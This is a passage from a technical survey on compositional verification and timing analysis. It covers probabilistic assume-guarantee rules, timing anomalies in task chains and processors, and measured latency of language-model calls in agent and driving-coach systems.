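- It must confirm that the surroundings are suitable by observing them. An advance assumption or a worst-case limit does not count.
- It must enforce safe movement while the movement happens. A simulation or a worst-case limit calculated beforehand does not count.

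The necessary information becomes available at three different times, so a check at any one time fails at least one requirement. Bensalem and colleagues consider designs that merge two of the layers and find that each either breaks a requirement or still performs the checks in separate stages. They count a single component that checks at all three times as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries. The argument assumes that the surroundings are sometimes unsuitable and that movement sometimes goes wrong even in suitable ones, which is realistic for a robot.

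The conclusion follows, but the requirements already assume most of it. Anyone who accepts a worst-case limit for one kind of safety can do without that layer. Bensalem and colleagues reject such limits because they would block too many useful actions. That is a practical judgement, and it is more convincing for some systems than others. For example, a low speed limit might be acceptable for a delivery robot but useless for an ambulance. The point about timing is harder to dispute, since an early check can't detect a fact that only arises later.

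Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably estimate the required probabilities for language-model agents. Standard methods assume independent samples, but an agent's steps each depend on earlier ones. Developers would also have to re-estimate the probabilities whenever they changed the model. The proposal therefore describes what a certificate should contain but doesn't yet provide one.

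### Contracts with probabilities

Software can calculate how reliable a component is if engineers can write out its possible states and the probability of each step between them. *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2010) gives rules for combining these calculations without modeling the whole system.

The models contain random steps and open choices. An open choice, such as which of two messages arrives first, has no fixed probability. A scheduler is any rule that settles the open choices, and it can depend on everything that has happened so far. A component guarantees a property with probability 0.98 only if the property holds with probability at least 0.98 under every scheduler.

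The main rule has two premises. The first component must satisfy a property A with probability at least a in any system. The second component must satisfy a property G with probability at least g in any system where A holds with probability at least a. If both premises hold, the chained components satisfy G with probability at least g.

In the paper's example, a controller is supposed to send a device a warning before shutting it down, but omits the warning 20% of the time. The device always shuts down correctly after a warning, and 90% of the time without one. Engineers first verify that the controller sends the warning with probability at least 0.8. They then check the device alone, under every scheduler in which the warning arrives with at least that probability. In the worst case, the device receives no warning 20% of the time and fails in a tenth of those cases. The pair therefore works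 with probability at least 0.98, which is also the exact probability.

The underlying model assumes a form of independence, even though this rule does not multiply the two components' success rates. Once the history so far is fixed, each component makes its own random draw. The device's failure rate without a warning is therefore 10% regardless of why the warning is missing. If a power fault could both suppress the warning and damage the device, engineers would have to include that fault in the model. They would also have to include a forged receipt that could mislead both the language model and the monitor.

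Another rule covers redundant components that have no events in common. If one meets its guarantee with probability g1 and the other with probability g2, at least one does so with probability g1 + g2 − g1 × g2. This is the product rule applied to failures. The redundancy rule doesn't cover the refund agent, because its model and monitor both receive the retriever's record.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested their method, which verifies a system by its components, on an algorithm that lets computers in a network reach agreement. For one version, the method took 30 seconds and gave the same result as verifying the whole system, which took more than five hours. For the largest version, which had about two billion states, whole-system verification ran out of memory, while their method finished in under eight minutes.

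The results were less precise for a protocol that gives new devices a network address. In one setting, the true probability of error was about one in a billion, but the method could only show that it was below about one in 100,000, a limit nearly 10,000 times too high. Engineers also had to write the assumptions by hand. Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning*, later developed a way to generate them automatically.

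### Components that look the same in isolation

Two components can produce the same outputs with the same probabilities when tested alone, yet behave differently in a larger system. The smallest example uses a coin and two components that each call heads or tails after a start signal. The choice between heads and tails is open. The early caller settles it when the signal arrives, and the late caller only when it announces the call. Their calls alone can't distinguish them, because a scheduler can make either one call heads with any probability.

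If a fair coin lands just after the signal, the early caller has already committed to a choice, so it is right exactly half the time under every scheduler. The late caller has not yet chosen, so a scheduler that can see the coin can make that caller always right or always wrong. A guarantee that the call is right at least half the time therefore holds only for the early caller.

*Observing Branching Structure Through Probabilistic Contexts* (Lynch, Segala and Vaandrager, 2007) describes the general mechanism by which components can become dependent even though each makes its own random draws. The scheduler of the combined system can settle an open choice in one component according to a random outcome in another.

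Segala showed in his 1995 doctoral thesis that a stricter comparison, called probabilistic simulation, does survive combination. To simulate another component, a component must match each of the other's steps and reach a corresponding state, from which it can match whatever comes next. The early caller fails this test because, once committed, it can make only one of the two calls. Lynch and colleagues prove that no looser comparison is enough, because whenever one component cannot simulate another, the difference shows up in some larger system.

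Eisentraut, Godskesen and colleagues (2015) note an objection that schedulers of this kind are unrealistically powerful. In a real system, making a choice after a random outcome is a problem only if something lets that outcome influence the choice. Ordinary workloads can allow this. Suppose the shop's staff inspect one of every two refunds. If they choose which one before the language model decides, its errors cannot affect their choice. If they choose afterwards and tend to skip long explanations, they may keep missing the cases where the model is most often wrong. Both procedures inspect half of all refunds, so counting inspections would not show which one the staff used.

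### Verification from measured error rates

Nobody can write out the states and step probabilities of a large neural network by hand. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) replaces the network with a table of its measured error rates. The paper applies this method to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway and its heading from a camera picture. A controller steers according to these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture, so the network's output affects its later inputs in a closed loop.

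The method has four steps:

1. Divide the aircraft's possible positions and angles into a limited number of states.
2. For each state, run the network on stored pictures taken in that state and count how often it gives each estimate.
3. Replace the camera and the network with a random draw that has the same frequencies.
4. Combine this with models of the controller and the aircraft, and calculate the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline.

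The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The model contains only the network's error rates, so the size of the network no longer matters.

Those rates depend heavily on the light. TaxiNet estimated the angle correctly in 91.25% of bright pictures but only 53.87% of dark ones, so Watson and colleagues made a separate table for each. They then calculated the risk over two periods of 20 steps for an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead with at least 90% probability.

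| Lighting in the two periods | Highest probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all pictures | 30.7% |

The single table overstates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and understates the risk in the dark by almost half. An average error rate that is correct for the whole dataset can therefore be misleading for every journey.

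Watson and colleagues also give a rule for combining the error limits of two consecutive periods. If the probability of error is at most e1 in the first period and e2 in the second, it is at most 1 − (1 − e1) × (1 − e2) over both, provided that the first period leaves the aircraft in a condition that the second period's limit covers. The formula resembles the product rule but doesn't assume that the periods are independent, because e2 applies to every permitted starting condition, including those the first period produces. The combined limit grows quickly with the number of periods. With a 15% limit per period, as in one of the paper's small examples, the limit for ten periods is about 80%.

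Separate rates for each state also give some protection when engineers change the controller. If a new controller let the aircraft drift from the centreline more often, the calculation would use the rates for off-centre states more often, whereas a single accuracy figure could not reflect the change.

The protection ends when the controller changes which pictures the network sees within a state. The model treats each picture as a fresh random draw that depends only on the state and the lighting, but in a real loop the picture also depends on how the aircraft got there. Suppose the network misreads 10% of the stored pictures for some state, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway after three misreadings in a row. With fresh draws, the probability of this is one in 1,000. But if the controller holds the aircraft almost still, the camera may take nearly the same picture three times. A network that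 misreads the first will probably misread the others, so the probability could be close to one in ten, even though the measured error rate is the same.

Changes elsewhere in a pipeline can have the same effect on a language model. Suppose the refund model gets 10 of every 1,000 requests wrong, all among the 200 hardest. To save money, the shop adds a simple program that handles the other 800 before they reach the model. The model now receives only the 200 hardest and still gets 10 wrong, so its accuracy falls from 99% to 95% although nobody has changed it.

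## Scheduling theory for chains of fixed tasks

Changes elsewhere in a pipeline can also affect when a component's output arrives. The refund agent's end-to-end latency was nine seconds, the sum of its four components' times. That sum is correct if each component starts as soon as the previous one finishes and nothing else uses the hardware. But in cars and industrial machines, tasks often share a processor and start at fixed intervals, whether or not new data has arrived. The real delay can then be far longer than the sum of their running times, and a task that finishes early can make the whole system respond later. Engineers can still calculate a reliable upper limit on the delay if every program is a fixed task.

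### Waiting for a turn and for fresh data

A task's worst-case execution time leaves out waiting, because it is the longest the task can take when nothing interrupts it. Its response time runs from when the task becomes ready until it finishes, so it includes the time when other tasks are using the processor.

*Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tasks on one processor. The example has no unit of time, but milliseconds would be realistic.

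| Task | Becomes ready every | Shortest running time | Longest running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor task | 2 ms | 0.5 ms | 1 ms |
| Unrelated task | 6 ms | 0.5 ms | 2.5 ms |
| Output task | 6 ms | 0.5 ms | 0.5 ms |

The output task acts on the sensor task's latest result, for instance by adjusting a brake, and the unrelated task exchanges no data with either. All three tasks first become ready at time 0. The sensor task has the shortest period, so it has the highest priority and interrupts the others whenever it becomes ready. If the unrelated task and the output task are both waiting, the unrelated task goes first.

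To find a task's longest response time, engineers add its own execution time to the time higher-priority tasks can delay it. The number of interruptions depends on the response time, so they repeat the calculation until the answer stops changing, as Hahn explains in *Defining Compositionality in Execution Time Analysis* (2014). The unrelated task needs up to 2.5 ms. In that time, the sensor task becomes ready twice, at 0 and 2 ms, and takes up to 1 ms each time, which raises the estimate to 4.5 ms. A third sensor run, at 4 ms, raises it to 5.5 ms. The next run comes at 6 ms, after the unrelated task has finished, so the longest response time is 5.5 ms. The same method gives 6 ms for the output task, which runs for only 0.5 ms.

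The sensor task and the output task form a cause-effect chain, in which one task's output is the next one's input. Engineers describe the timing of such a chain with two measures:

- The longest reaction time is the longest time from an outside event to the first output that takes it into account. It matters when a driver presses a button.
- The greatest data age is the longest time between taking a sample and the last moment when the system still acts on it. It matters when a controller steers continuously by its sensors.

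*On the Equivalence of Maximum Reaction Time and Maximum Data Age* (Günzel, Teper and colleagues, 2023) proves that the two values are equal under almost any scheduling method, even for tasks that start at irregular times. Engineers therefore need to calculate only one of them.

### An early finish that delays the reaction

In the three-task example, the sensor task takes a sample when it becomes ready and stores its result when it finishes. The output task reads the latest stored result when it starts. The table compares two schedules that differ only in how long the unrelated task runs the first time.

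| Time (ms) | Unrelated task takes 2.5 ms | Unrelated task takes 0.5 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Sensor task, sample from 0 | Sensor task, sample from 0 |
| 1 to 1.5 | Unrelated task | Unrelated task, finishes |
| 1.5 to 2 | Unrelated task | Output task, uses sample from 0 |
| 2 to 3 | Sensor task, sample from 2 | Sensor task, sample from 2 |
| 3 to 4 | Unrelated task | Idle |
| 4 to 5 | Sensor task, sample from 4 | Sensor task, sample from 4 |
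| 5 to 5.5 | Unrelated task, finishes | Idle |
| 5.5 to 6 | Output task, uses sample from 4 | Idle |

From 6 ms onwards, every task takes its longest time in both schedules, so the output task next runs from 11.5 to 12.

In the first schedule, the slowest reaction is to an event that occurs just after the sample at 4. The event waits 2 ms for the next sample, at 6. The sensor task takes 1 ms to process it, the result waits 4.5 ms for the output task, and the output task takes 0.5 ms. The reaction comes at 12, 8 ms after the event, although the longest running times of the two tasks in the chain add up to only 1.5 ms. The data age is also 8 ms, because the output produced at 6 is based on the sample from 4 and is not replaced until 12.

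In the second schedule, the output task runs at 1.5 and uses the sample from 0. An event just after 0 appears in the sample taken at 2, but the output task has already run by then. The system again reacts at 12, now 12 ms after the event. Engineers call this a timing anomaly because the system took longer to respond even though one task finished sooner.

The chain is slower in the second schedule because the output task ran on older data. No task finished later than in the first schedule, and the output task finished its first run 4 ms earlier, so the second schedule would look better to engineers who checked each task against its own deadline.

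The longest reaction time changes in jumps. It is 8 ms if the unrelated task takes at least 2 ms. If that task takes between 1 and 2 ms, the output task misses one more sample and the longest reaction time rises to 10 ms. If it takes less than 1 ms, the longest reaction time is 12 ms. A small decrease in one task's running time can therefore delay the reaction by a full sensor period.

The longest reaction time is 8 ms when every task always takes its longest time and 7.5 ms when every task always takes its shortest. The 12 ms case occurs only when a short run of the unrelated task is followed by a long one, so testing the two extremes would not reveal it.

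Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why the slowest reaction may not occur in the schedule where every task runs for its longest time. First, when tasks finish early, data can take paths that never occur in that schedule, as in the example. Second, even when the path stays the same, the reading and writing times in that schedule may not be the extreme ones.

### Anomalies in batches of tasks and inside processors

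Engineers have known about timing anomalies since the 1960s. In *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, Graham (1966) studied several identical processors working through one list of tasks, where each processor takes the first ready task on the list whenever it becomes free. He showed that the whole batch can take longer if the tasks become shorter, if fewer tasks have to wait for others, or if there are more processors. He credits an earlier report by Richards with first pointing this out.

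Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College, *Scheduling Anomalies*, give an example with nine tasks. Task 9 takes 9 units of time and must wait for task 1. Tasks 5 to 8 take 4 units each and must wait for task 4. With three processors, task 9 starts at 3 and the batch finishes at 12. A fourth processor lets task 4 start immediately, so tasks 5 to 8 become ready sooner and occupy all four processors before task 9 can start. This delays the start of task 9 to 6 and the end of the batch to 15. With three processors and the same scheduling rule, the batch finishes at 16 if there are fewer ordering constraints, or at 13 if every task is instead one unit shorter.

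Graham also proved how bad the effect can be. If the original schedule uses n processors and the new one uses n′, then:

new total time ÷ original total time ≤ 1 + (n − 1)/n′

If the number of processors, n, is the same in both cases, the limit is 2 − 1/n, so the total time can never double. In the nine-task example with three processors, no such change could raise the total above 20.

The proof is short when both schedules use the same number of processors, n. Whenever a processor is idle in the new schedule, another is working on a task from the same sequence, in which each task had to wait for the one before. That sequence can't take longer than the whole original schedule, because its tasks also had to run one after another there. The total idle time is therefore at most n − 1 times the length of the original schedule, and the total work is at most n times that length. Dividing the sum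 by n shows that the new schedule takes at most 2 − 1/n times as long as the original.

For a single processor, the formula gives 1, so shorter tasks can never delay the end of a batch. But Graham's limit concerns when all the work is finished, while a chain's reaction time also depends on which data each task uses, so the anomaly in the three-task chain occurs even on a single processor.

Lundqvist and Stenström (1999), in *Timing Anomalies in Dynamically Scheduled Microprocessors*, found a related effect in processors that choose the order of their own instructions. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory. Lundqvist and Stenström showed that a program can take longer after an instruction finds its data in the cache (a hit) than after the processor has to fetch the data from slower main memory (a miss).

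The cause resembles Graham's. Suppose instruction B needs the result of instruction A, and B and C need the same part of the processor. After a hit, A finishes early and B starts at once, so C and every instruction that depends on it have to wait. After a miss, B isn't ready yet, so C goes first and B can run later alongside other work.

This makes execution times much harder to calculate. An analyst who doesn't know whether an access will hit or miss can't assume a miss, because the hit may lead to the longer run. Each unknown access doubles the number of combinations, which quickly becomes too large to examine.

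*A Definition and Classification of Timing Anomalies*, by Reineke, Wachter and colleagues, describes two further kinds of anomaly that can occur even in simpler processors that execute instructions in order. One arises when a processor predicts which instructions come next and fetches them in advance. After a cache hit, it may fetch many wrong instructions and push useful data out of the cache, whereas a miss can take so long that the processor detects the error before fetching them. The other arises from unusual cache replacement rules, under which a miss can leave the cache in a better state for later instructions.

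Some processors are designed to make timing predictable. Rouizi, Asavoae and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Timing Anomalies in Predictable In-Order Pipelines*, examined one called SIC, which serves memory requests in program order and does not guess the outcome of branches. They proved that SIC is free of one kind of timing anomaly, in which a locally faster event makes a program slower overall. They also found that SIC still allows another kind, in which a local delay can cause a larger overall delay.

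### When separate times can be added

Engineers would like to calculate the delay from each source separately and add up the results. Hahn gives the condition for doing this. A way of splitting a system's running time into parts is timing compositional if, from every possible starting state, the actual time does not exceed the combined limits for the parts. The limits are usually added, but the maximum can be used instead if the parts work in parallel.

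For example, a program might run on a computer with four processor cores that share one connection to memory. The program calculates for up to 10 ms and accesses memory up to 1,000 times, for 1 microsecond each. If the cores take turns, each access waits for at most one access from each of the other three cores. The program then takes at most 14 ms (10 ms of calculation, 1 ms of memory access and 3 ms of waiting), no matter what the other cores run.

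Hahn distinguishes this property from composability, which means that a component's timing does not depend on its surroundings at all. Designers can make the cores composable by giving each one fixed time slots on the connection and its own section of the cache. Alternatively, they can leave both shared and allow for the worst possible interference, as in the 14 ms calculation.

Shared caches can make such sums unsafe. When one task interrupts another, it may push the other's data out of the cache, and the interrupted task must then reload it. If each reload adds at most a fixed delay, engineers can count the possible reloads and add their total delay. On some processors, however, a single cache miss can keep causing further delays for as long as the program runs, so no fixed allowance per miss is enough.

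A small delay in one task can also cause a much larger delay in another. Suppose the unrelated task in the three-task example needs 0.1 ms to reload its data after each of its two interruptions. It then finishes at 5.7 ms instead of 5.5 ms, and the output task still has 0.2 ms of work left at 6 ms. The sensor task and the next run of the unrelated task take priority at that point, so the output task finishes just before 12 ms, almost 6 ms later than it would have without the reloads.

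Main memory also adds delays. The most common type has to refresh its contents regularly, and a program that needs data during a refresh must wait. Engineers can multiply the longest delay per refresh by the number of refreshes and add the result to the program's running time. The longer run may include more refreshes, so they repeat the calculation until the result stops changing, as they do for response times.

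The same reasoning applies to accelerators, which are processors specialised for one kind of calculation, such as the graphics processor that the refund agent's two models might share. Other tasks on an accelerator may delay a task by making it wait or by displacing its data from the accelerator's memory. Engineers can account for these delays only if they know what other tasks can be submitted.

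Rouizi and colleagues warn that timing anomalies can make a sum of separate limits too low, because analysing each part alone can miss how the parts affect each other. Hahn agrees that this can happen but argues that an anomaly inside one part does not always prevent engineers from adding the times. For example, a processor can stop all other work while it handles a cache miss. Every miss then adds a predictable delay, even if the rest of the processor has anomalies. Stopping work this way makes the processor slower.

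*Towards a Safe Compositional Real-Time Scheduling Theory for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, 2013) explains why adding a safety margin to each task can fail. An interrupt from a device can occur at any moment. If engineers count its duration as part of some task's execution time, they assume that it occurs when the scheduler runs that task, which may be wrong. The total overhead also grows with the number of tasks in the whole system, which a component's developer may not know.

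Phan adds that the effects of small clock errors can spread between computers. Suppose two computers each send a message to a third, and the more urgent message should arrive first. If the other sender's clock is slightly fast, its message arrives first. The third computer then runs the less urgent task first, and the urgent one may miss its deadline. The third computer's messages also leave at different times, which can disturb other computers' schedules.

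### Safe limits that are too high

A sum can be safe but too high to be useful. Hahn measures the excess as the smallest factor and fixed amount by which the sum can exceed the actual time. Shared caches can make the excess large, because engineers who don't know what the other cores will be running usually assume, to be safe, that every access to the shared cache is a miss.

*Reducing End-to-End Latency of Cause-Effect Chains with Shared Cache Analysis* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the schedule to lower these limits. In the system they modelled, a hit in the shared cache takes 6 processor cycles and a miss takes 30, so the usual assumption can overstate the time for an access fivefold. Their method works out when each block of a program could run, and counts a conflict between two cores only if both could use the same part of the cache at the same time.

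Compared with treating every access as a miss, this lowered the average limit on end-to-end latency by up to 34% with two cores and 26% with four. The improvement was in the latency engineers could guarantee, not in how fast the programs ran. It was smaller for longer chains. With four cores and four tasks per chain, it was at most 10%, and the analysis took almost 19 minutes on average. The analysis assumes hardware without timing anomalies. On hardware that has them, even treating every access as a miss might not give a safe limit.

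The higher limit, which counts every access as a miss, stays valid when developers replace the program on another core. The lower limit is less compositional because it is calculated from a particular schedule and holds only for that schedule, so changing the program on one core can invalidate the limits for all the others.

### Three ways to remove the anomaly

The simplest fix is to make every task last as long as its worst-case execution time. If a task finishes early, the scheduler keeps the processor reserved until the full time has passed. In the three-task example, the output task then always starts at 5.5, and the longest reaction time stays at 8 ms. Zhu and colleagues, in their work on timing anomalies, trace this method to Günzel, Chen and colleagues' *Timing Analysis of Asynchronized Distributed Cause-Effect Chains*. Tasks finish early in most runs, but the system never benefits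 from the time saved, so the average reaction is slow.

Another method, logical execution time, fixes when tasks exchange data. Each task reads its inputs at the start of its period and publishes its output at the end, regardless of when it runs in between. Finishing early therefore doesn't change which data the next task reads.

The delay can be long. In the three-task example, an event occurs just after 4 ms. The sensor task samples it at 6 ms and publishes the result at 8 ms. The output task reads that result at 12 ms and publishes its own at 18 ms. The longest reaction time is therefore 14 ms, longer than the 12 ms caused by the anomaly.

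In return, the reaction time depends only on when the two tasks in the chain exchange data. Developers can change the unrelated task or add new tasks without recalculating the reaction time, as long as every task still finishes within its period. Logical execution time therefore makes the chain's reaction time composable, unlike the original schedule or a limit based on the exact schedule.

Engineers can shorten the delay by giving up some of this independence. In the example, the processor is always free for the output task from 5.5 to 6, so that task could read its input at 5.5 and publish at 6. If the sensor task also published 1 ms after each sample, the longest reaction time would fall from 14 ms to 8 ms. These moments depend on the longest running time of the unrelated task, so developers would have to recalculate them if that task changed.

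The third method specifies which run of one task supplies data to which run of the next. Zhu and colleagues devised the three-task example to introduce it. Engineers first simulate the schedule with every task taking its longest possible time and record which result each run uses. In the example, the first run of the output task has to use the sample taken at time 4.

Two mechanisms preserve these connections while the system runs. The scheduler adjusts tasks' ready times and priorities so that no run can start before the run that supplies its input has finished. The system also keeps several recent results in memory, so that a delayed task can read the intended result even if a newer one has arrived. If the unrelated task finishes early, the output task waits for the sample from 4 and can start at 5 instead of 5.5, and the longest reaction time remains 8 ms.

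The proof that this removes anomalies has two steps. First, early finishes cannot create new data paths because the connections are fixed. Second, on a single processor with fixed priorities and fixed ready times, each run starts and finishes latest when every task takes its longest time. The simulated schedule therefore contains the slowest possible reaction, and engineers can read its exact value there.

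Zhu and colleagues tested the method on simulated task sets with the characteristics of car software. They generated 1,000 sets for each combination of settings, with 30 to 60 chains per set.

| Measure | Compared with | Result for fixed data flow |
|---|---|---|
| Longest reaction time | Best earlier limit for the unmodified schedule | 9–12% lower on average |
| Average latency | Running every task to its longest time | 11–41% lower |
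| Average latency | Unmodified schedule | 2–5% higher |
| Gap between longest and shortest reaction time | Unmodified schedule | 53–68% lower |

The 9–12% improvement covers only chains that had anomalies, since the results for the others were identical. It also compares an exact value with an earlier upper limit that may be higher than any reaction time that can occur, so some of the improvement may come from a more precise calculation rather than a faster system. The comparison with running every task to its longest time doesn't have this problem, because both methods have the same longest reaction time and differ only in the average.

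The method needed slightly more memory. In the thousands of task sets the researchers checked, it never caused a task to miss a deadline that the original schedule met, though they don't prove this always holds. All the tests used a single processor, so they don't show how well the method would work on several cores or with an accelerator.

### What engineers must know about each task

These methods require three facts about every task: an upper bound on its running time, its period and its data path.

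The bound has to cover everything that can happen while the task runs. Otherwise, the schedule in which every task takes its supposed maximum time is not the worst case. In the earlier example, 0.2 ms of unplanned reloading delayed an output by almost 6 ms. Tasks outside the chain need the bound too, because the unrelated task caused both that delay and the original anomaly.

The period determines how often one task can interrupt another and how long data has to wait. Some methods don't need an exact period. In *End-to-End Timing Analysis of Sporadic Cause-Effect Chains in Distributed Systems*, Dürr, von der Brüggen and colleagues analyse tasks that start irregularly but with a known minimum time between starts.

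The data path specifies which task uses which output. Engineers can't always calculate the timing of each task on the path separately. Phan gives the example of two tasks that share one end-to-end deadline. Giving the first task more time leaves less for the second, and the first task's deadline also affects when the second task's input arrives. The developers of the two components therefore have to agree on how to divide the time before either can give a guarantee.

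The refund agent's payment tool nearly meets these requirements. But the language model's running time varies too much for a tight bound, customers send requests at unpredictable times, and an agent that chooses its own tools has no fixed data path. *Probabilistic Reaction Time Analysis* (Günzel, Ueter and colleagues, 2023) relaxes one requirement by allowing response times to vary randomly and tasks to fail with some probability. It gives the probability that the chain reacts in time, but to use it, engineers need response-time probabilities that hold under the real workload.

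## Measurements of how a model call differs from a fixed task

Engineers can calculate an upper bound on a fixed task's running time from its program and hardware. For a language model, they rely mostly on measurements. The computation time is fairly predictable once the length of the answer is known. Most of the uncertainty comes from that length and from the server's other work, which can also change the answer.

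### Where the time goes

A call to a language model has three stages. The request waits until the server has room for it. The server then processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. Finally, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on the tokens before it.

In *TIMELYLLM*, Ling, Chen and Zhong (2024) timed a single request to Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one graphics processor. The prompt had 2,884 tokens and the answer had 15.

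| Part of the call | Time |
|---|---|
| Converting the prompt into tokens | 3 ms |
| Reading the prompt and producing the first token | 328 ms |
| Generating the other 14 tokens | 283 ms |
| Total | 614 ms |

Each later token took about 20 ms, so a 500-token answer to the same prompt would take more than ten seconds.

The table leaves out queueing. Most servers take requests in order of arrival, so an urgent request can wait behind less urgent ones. Ling and colleagues built a server that pauses work on a robot's plan once the robot has an action to carry out, works on other requests, and resumes before the robot needs its next instruction. This cut the robots' total waiting time by 84% compared with vLLM, a widely used server program. Waiting time therefore depends on the scheduling rule as well as the number of requests.

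Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Prediction for LLM Inference on NPU Systems*, tested how predictable the other two parts are. They used specialised AI processors from Google and Amazon. These run programs prepared for certain text lengths, such as 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and the server pads shorter texts to the next length up. For each length, two test runs are enough to work out the reading time and the time per token. The prediction is then:

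total time = reading time + number of answer tokens × time per token

The time per token changes whenever the growing text passes one of the prepared lengths. Across 248 combinations of processor, model, dataset and batch size, the average error was 2.15% and the largest was 11.47%.

Park and colleagues gave their method the true prompt and answer lengths and excluded queueing. Each combination covered many requests, so errors on single requests may have partly cancelled out. Even so, such a small error suggests that little uncertainty remains once the lengths are known and the request has the hardware it needs.

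Response time can be predictable without rising smoothly with prompt length. When one extra token took a prompt past 4,096 tokens, the time to the first token of the answer jumped from 71 to 171 ms. Adding up the times of individual operations also gave the wrong total. Sums of the smallest operations were up to 493% too high, and sums of somewhat larger units were about 60% too low. The software that prepares a model for these processors runs some operations at the same time, and it treats an operation differently when it stands alone. A sum that is too high is still a safe limit, but a deadline based on one that is 60% too low would be too short.

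### Predicting the time before the call

A scheduler needs an estimate before the model starts. Chen, Ye and Zhou (2025), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Inference Optimization under Prediction Uncertainty*, point out that a server knows a prompt's length on arrival but learns the answer's length only when the model finishes. They add that the upper limit on an answer's length is usually harder to predict than the lower limit.

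While a model generates an answer, the server stores intermediate results for every token, so longer answers need more memory. A server that reserves enough memory for the longest possible answers never runs out, but it can work on fewer requests at once. Chen and colleagues prove that if the longest possible answer is ten times as long as the shortest, this approach can make the requests' total latency more than 20 times what a scheduler given every answer's length in advance would achieve.

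Their alternative starts by assuming the shortest possible answer and raises the estimate as the text grows. Its worst case is far better, worsening only with the logarithm of the ratio between the longest and shortest answers. However, the server may run out of memory, cancel an unfinished answer and restart it later, so one customer's long answer can destroy the work done on another's.

Short answers on dedicated hardware are much easier to predict. In *How Long Will My Language Model Run?*, Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues (2026) timed two small models in 64 configurations that varied batch size, prompt length, output limit and decoding method. They fitted statistical methods to 32 configurations and tested them on 16 others. They also asked language models to estimate the times.

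| Method | Average error on the 16 configurations |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the median time | 64% |
| Linear regression | 6% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no examples | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, five examples | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no examples | 90% |

The methods had the output limit but not the actual output length. This mattered little here because the limit was only 64 or 128 tokens. The prompts were random strings of tokens, and the timer excluded queueing. The 5% figure therefore applies to a tightly capped call running alone on a processor, conditions very different from an open conversation on a busy server.

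Timing a component after only one start can make its running time look almost constant, even if it varies much more between starts. The researchers started the program three separate times for each configuration and timed ten calls after each start. Within one start, the standard deviation was typically 0.27% of the average time. Between starts it was typically 3.2%, and a few configurations varied by up to 20%.

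### A driving coach that missed its deadlines

Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026) show in *Agentic Driving Coach* what happens when developers measure a model alone and then connect it to other components. They simulated a student driver, a car, a road and a coach based on a language model. Every 100 ms, the program sent the model the car's speed and position and the driver's steering and head position. The model had to reply in at most 30 tokens, with a sentence of advice and one of three signals: no action needed, warn the driver, or take control, for instance by braking.

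The researchers ran three sizes of Llama 3 on a workstation. They timed 300 calls to each and used the longest time as that model's deadline. If an answer was late, a fixed routine took over with a safe action such as emergency braking. In the main test, a car started at 10 m/s and had to stop at a sign 100 m ahead.

| Parameters | Longest of 300 calls, used as the deadline | Distance covered in that time at 10 m/s | Result at the stop sign |
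|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 186 ms | 1.9 m | Car did not stop |
| 8 billion | 250 ms | 2.5 m | Car stopped |
| 70 billion | 613 ms | 6.1 m | Car stopped closer to the sign, with fewer interventions |

Some calls missed their deadlines, even though none of the 300 measured calls had taken longer than those deadlines. Prahlad and colleagues describe the misses as relatively rare, given how often the program called the model, and suggest three causes: the rest of the program competed with the model for the computer's resources, the calls came in quick succession, and some calls took longer when the driver's behaviour and the car's motion were changing rapidly. The second cause is plausible because all three deadlines exceed 100 ms, so one call could still be running when the next was due.

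In the other tests, the driver had to slow from 18 to 11 m/s or change lanes. The lane change produced the most missed deadlines, partly because the coach also had to check whether the driver had looked to the right. The load on the model depended on what the driver was doing, so it could not be measured from the 300 calls made outside the full system.

The smallest model had the shortest deadline and was the only one that failed to stop the car. It gave wrong instructions, which the emergency routine did not catch because it responds only to late answers. A faster model can therefore improve the timing guarantee while making the system more dangerous. The task may not have needed a language model, since the prompt stated the rules as comparisons that an ordinary program could evaluate correctly every time, such as taking control if the distance was at most 25 m and the speed was above 2.5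 m/s.

### What deterministic coordination covers

Prahlad and colleagues connected the components with Lingua Franca, an open-source framework for programs whose parts run at the same time. In many such programs, the order in which two messages take effect depends on chance delays in the computer. Lingua Franca fixes the order by rule. It also represents delays explicitly, such as the half second the simulated driver needs to respond. The researchers describe the result as a function:

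behaviour = F(initial state, driver's actions, car and surroundings, coach's input)

Each set of inputs produces exactly one behaviour. The coach's input includes both the content of each answer and the time it arrives. In the experiments, identical inputs always produced the same missed deadlines, emergency actions and car movement.

Engineers who record the model's answers and their arrival times can look for faults by replaying a failed run exactly, changing one component and seeing whether the failure disappears.

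The model can still answer differently, or later, on the next run. In contract terms, the coordination's guarantee assumes that the model gives certain answers at certain times, and no component guarantees that it will. One successful stop therefore shows only that the car stops when the model gives the same answers at the same times as in that run.

### Why the longest measured time is not a bound

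Some calls would probably have missed their deadlines even if conditions had stayed the same. If call times are independent and follow the same distribution, each of any 301 calls is equally likely to be the longest, so the next call has a one in 301 chance of taking longer than the previous 300. At ten calls a second, that is about one missed deadline every 30 seconds.

A sample of 300 calls supports the weaker claim that no more than 1% of calls will take longer than the slowest of the 300. Engineers can be about 95% confident of this as long as conditions don't change, because if 1% of all calls took longer than some limit, the chance that 300 calls in a row stayed below it would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

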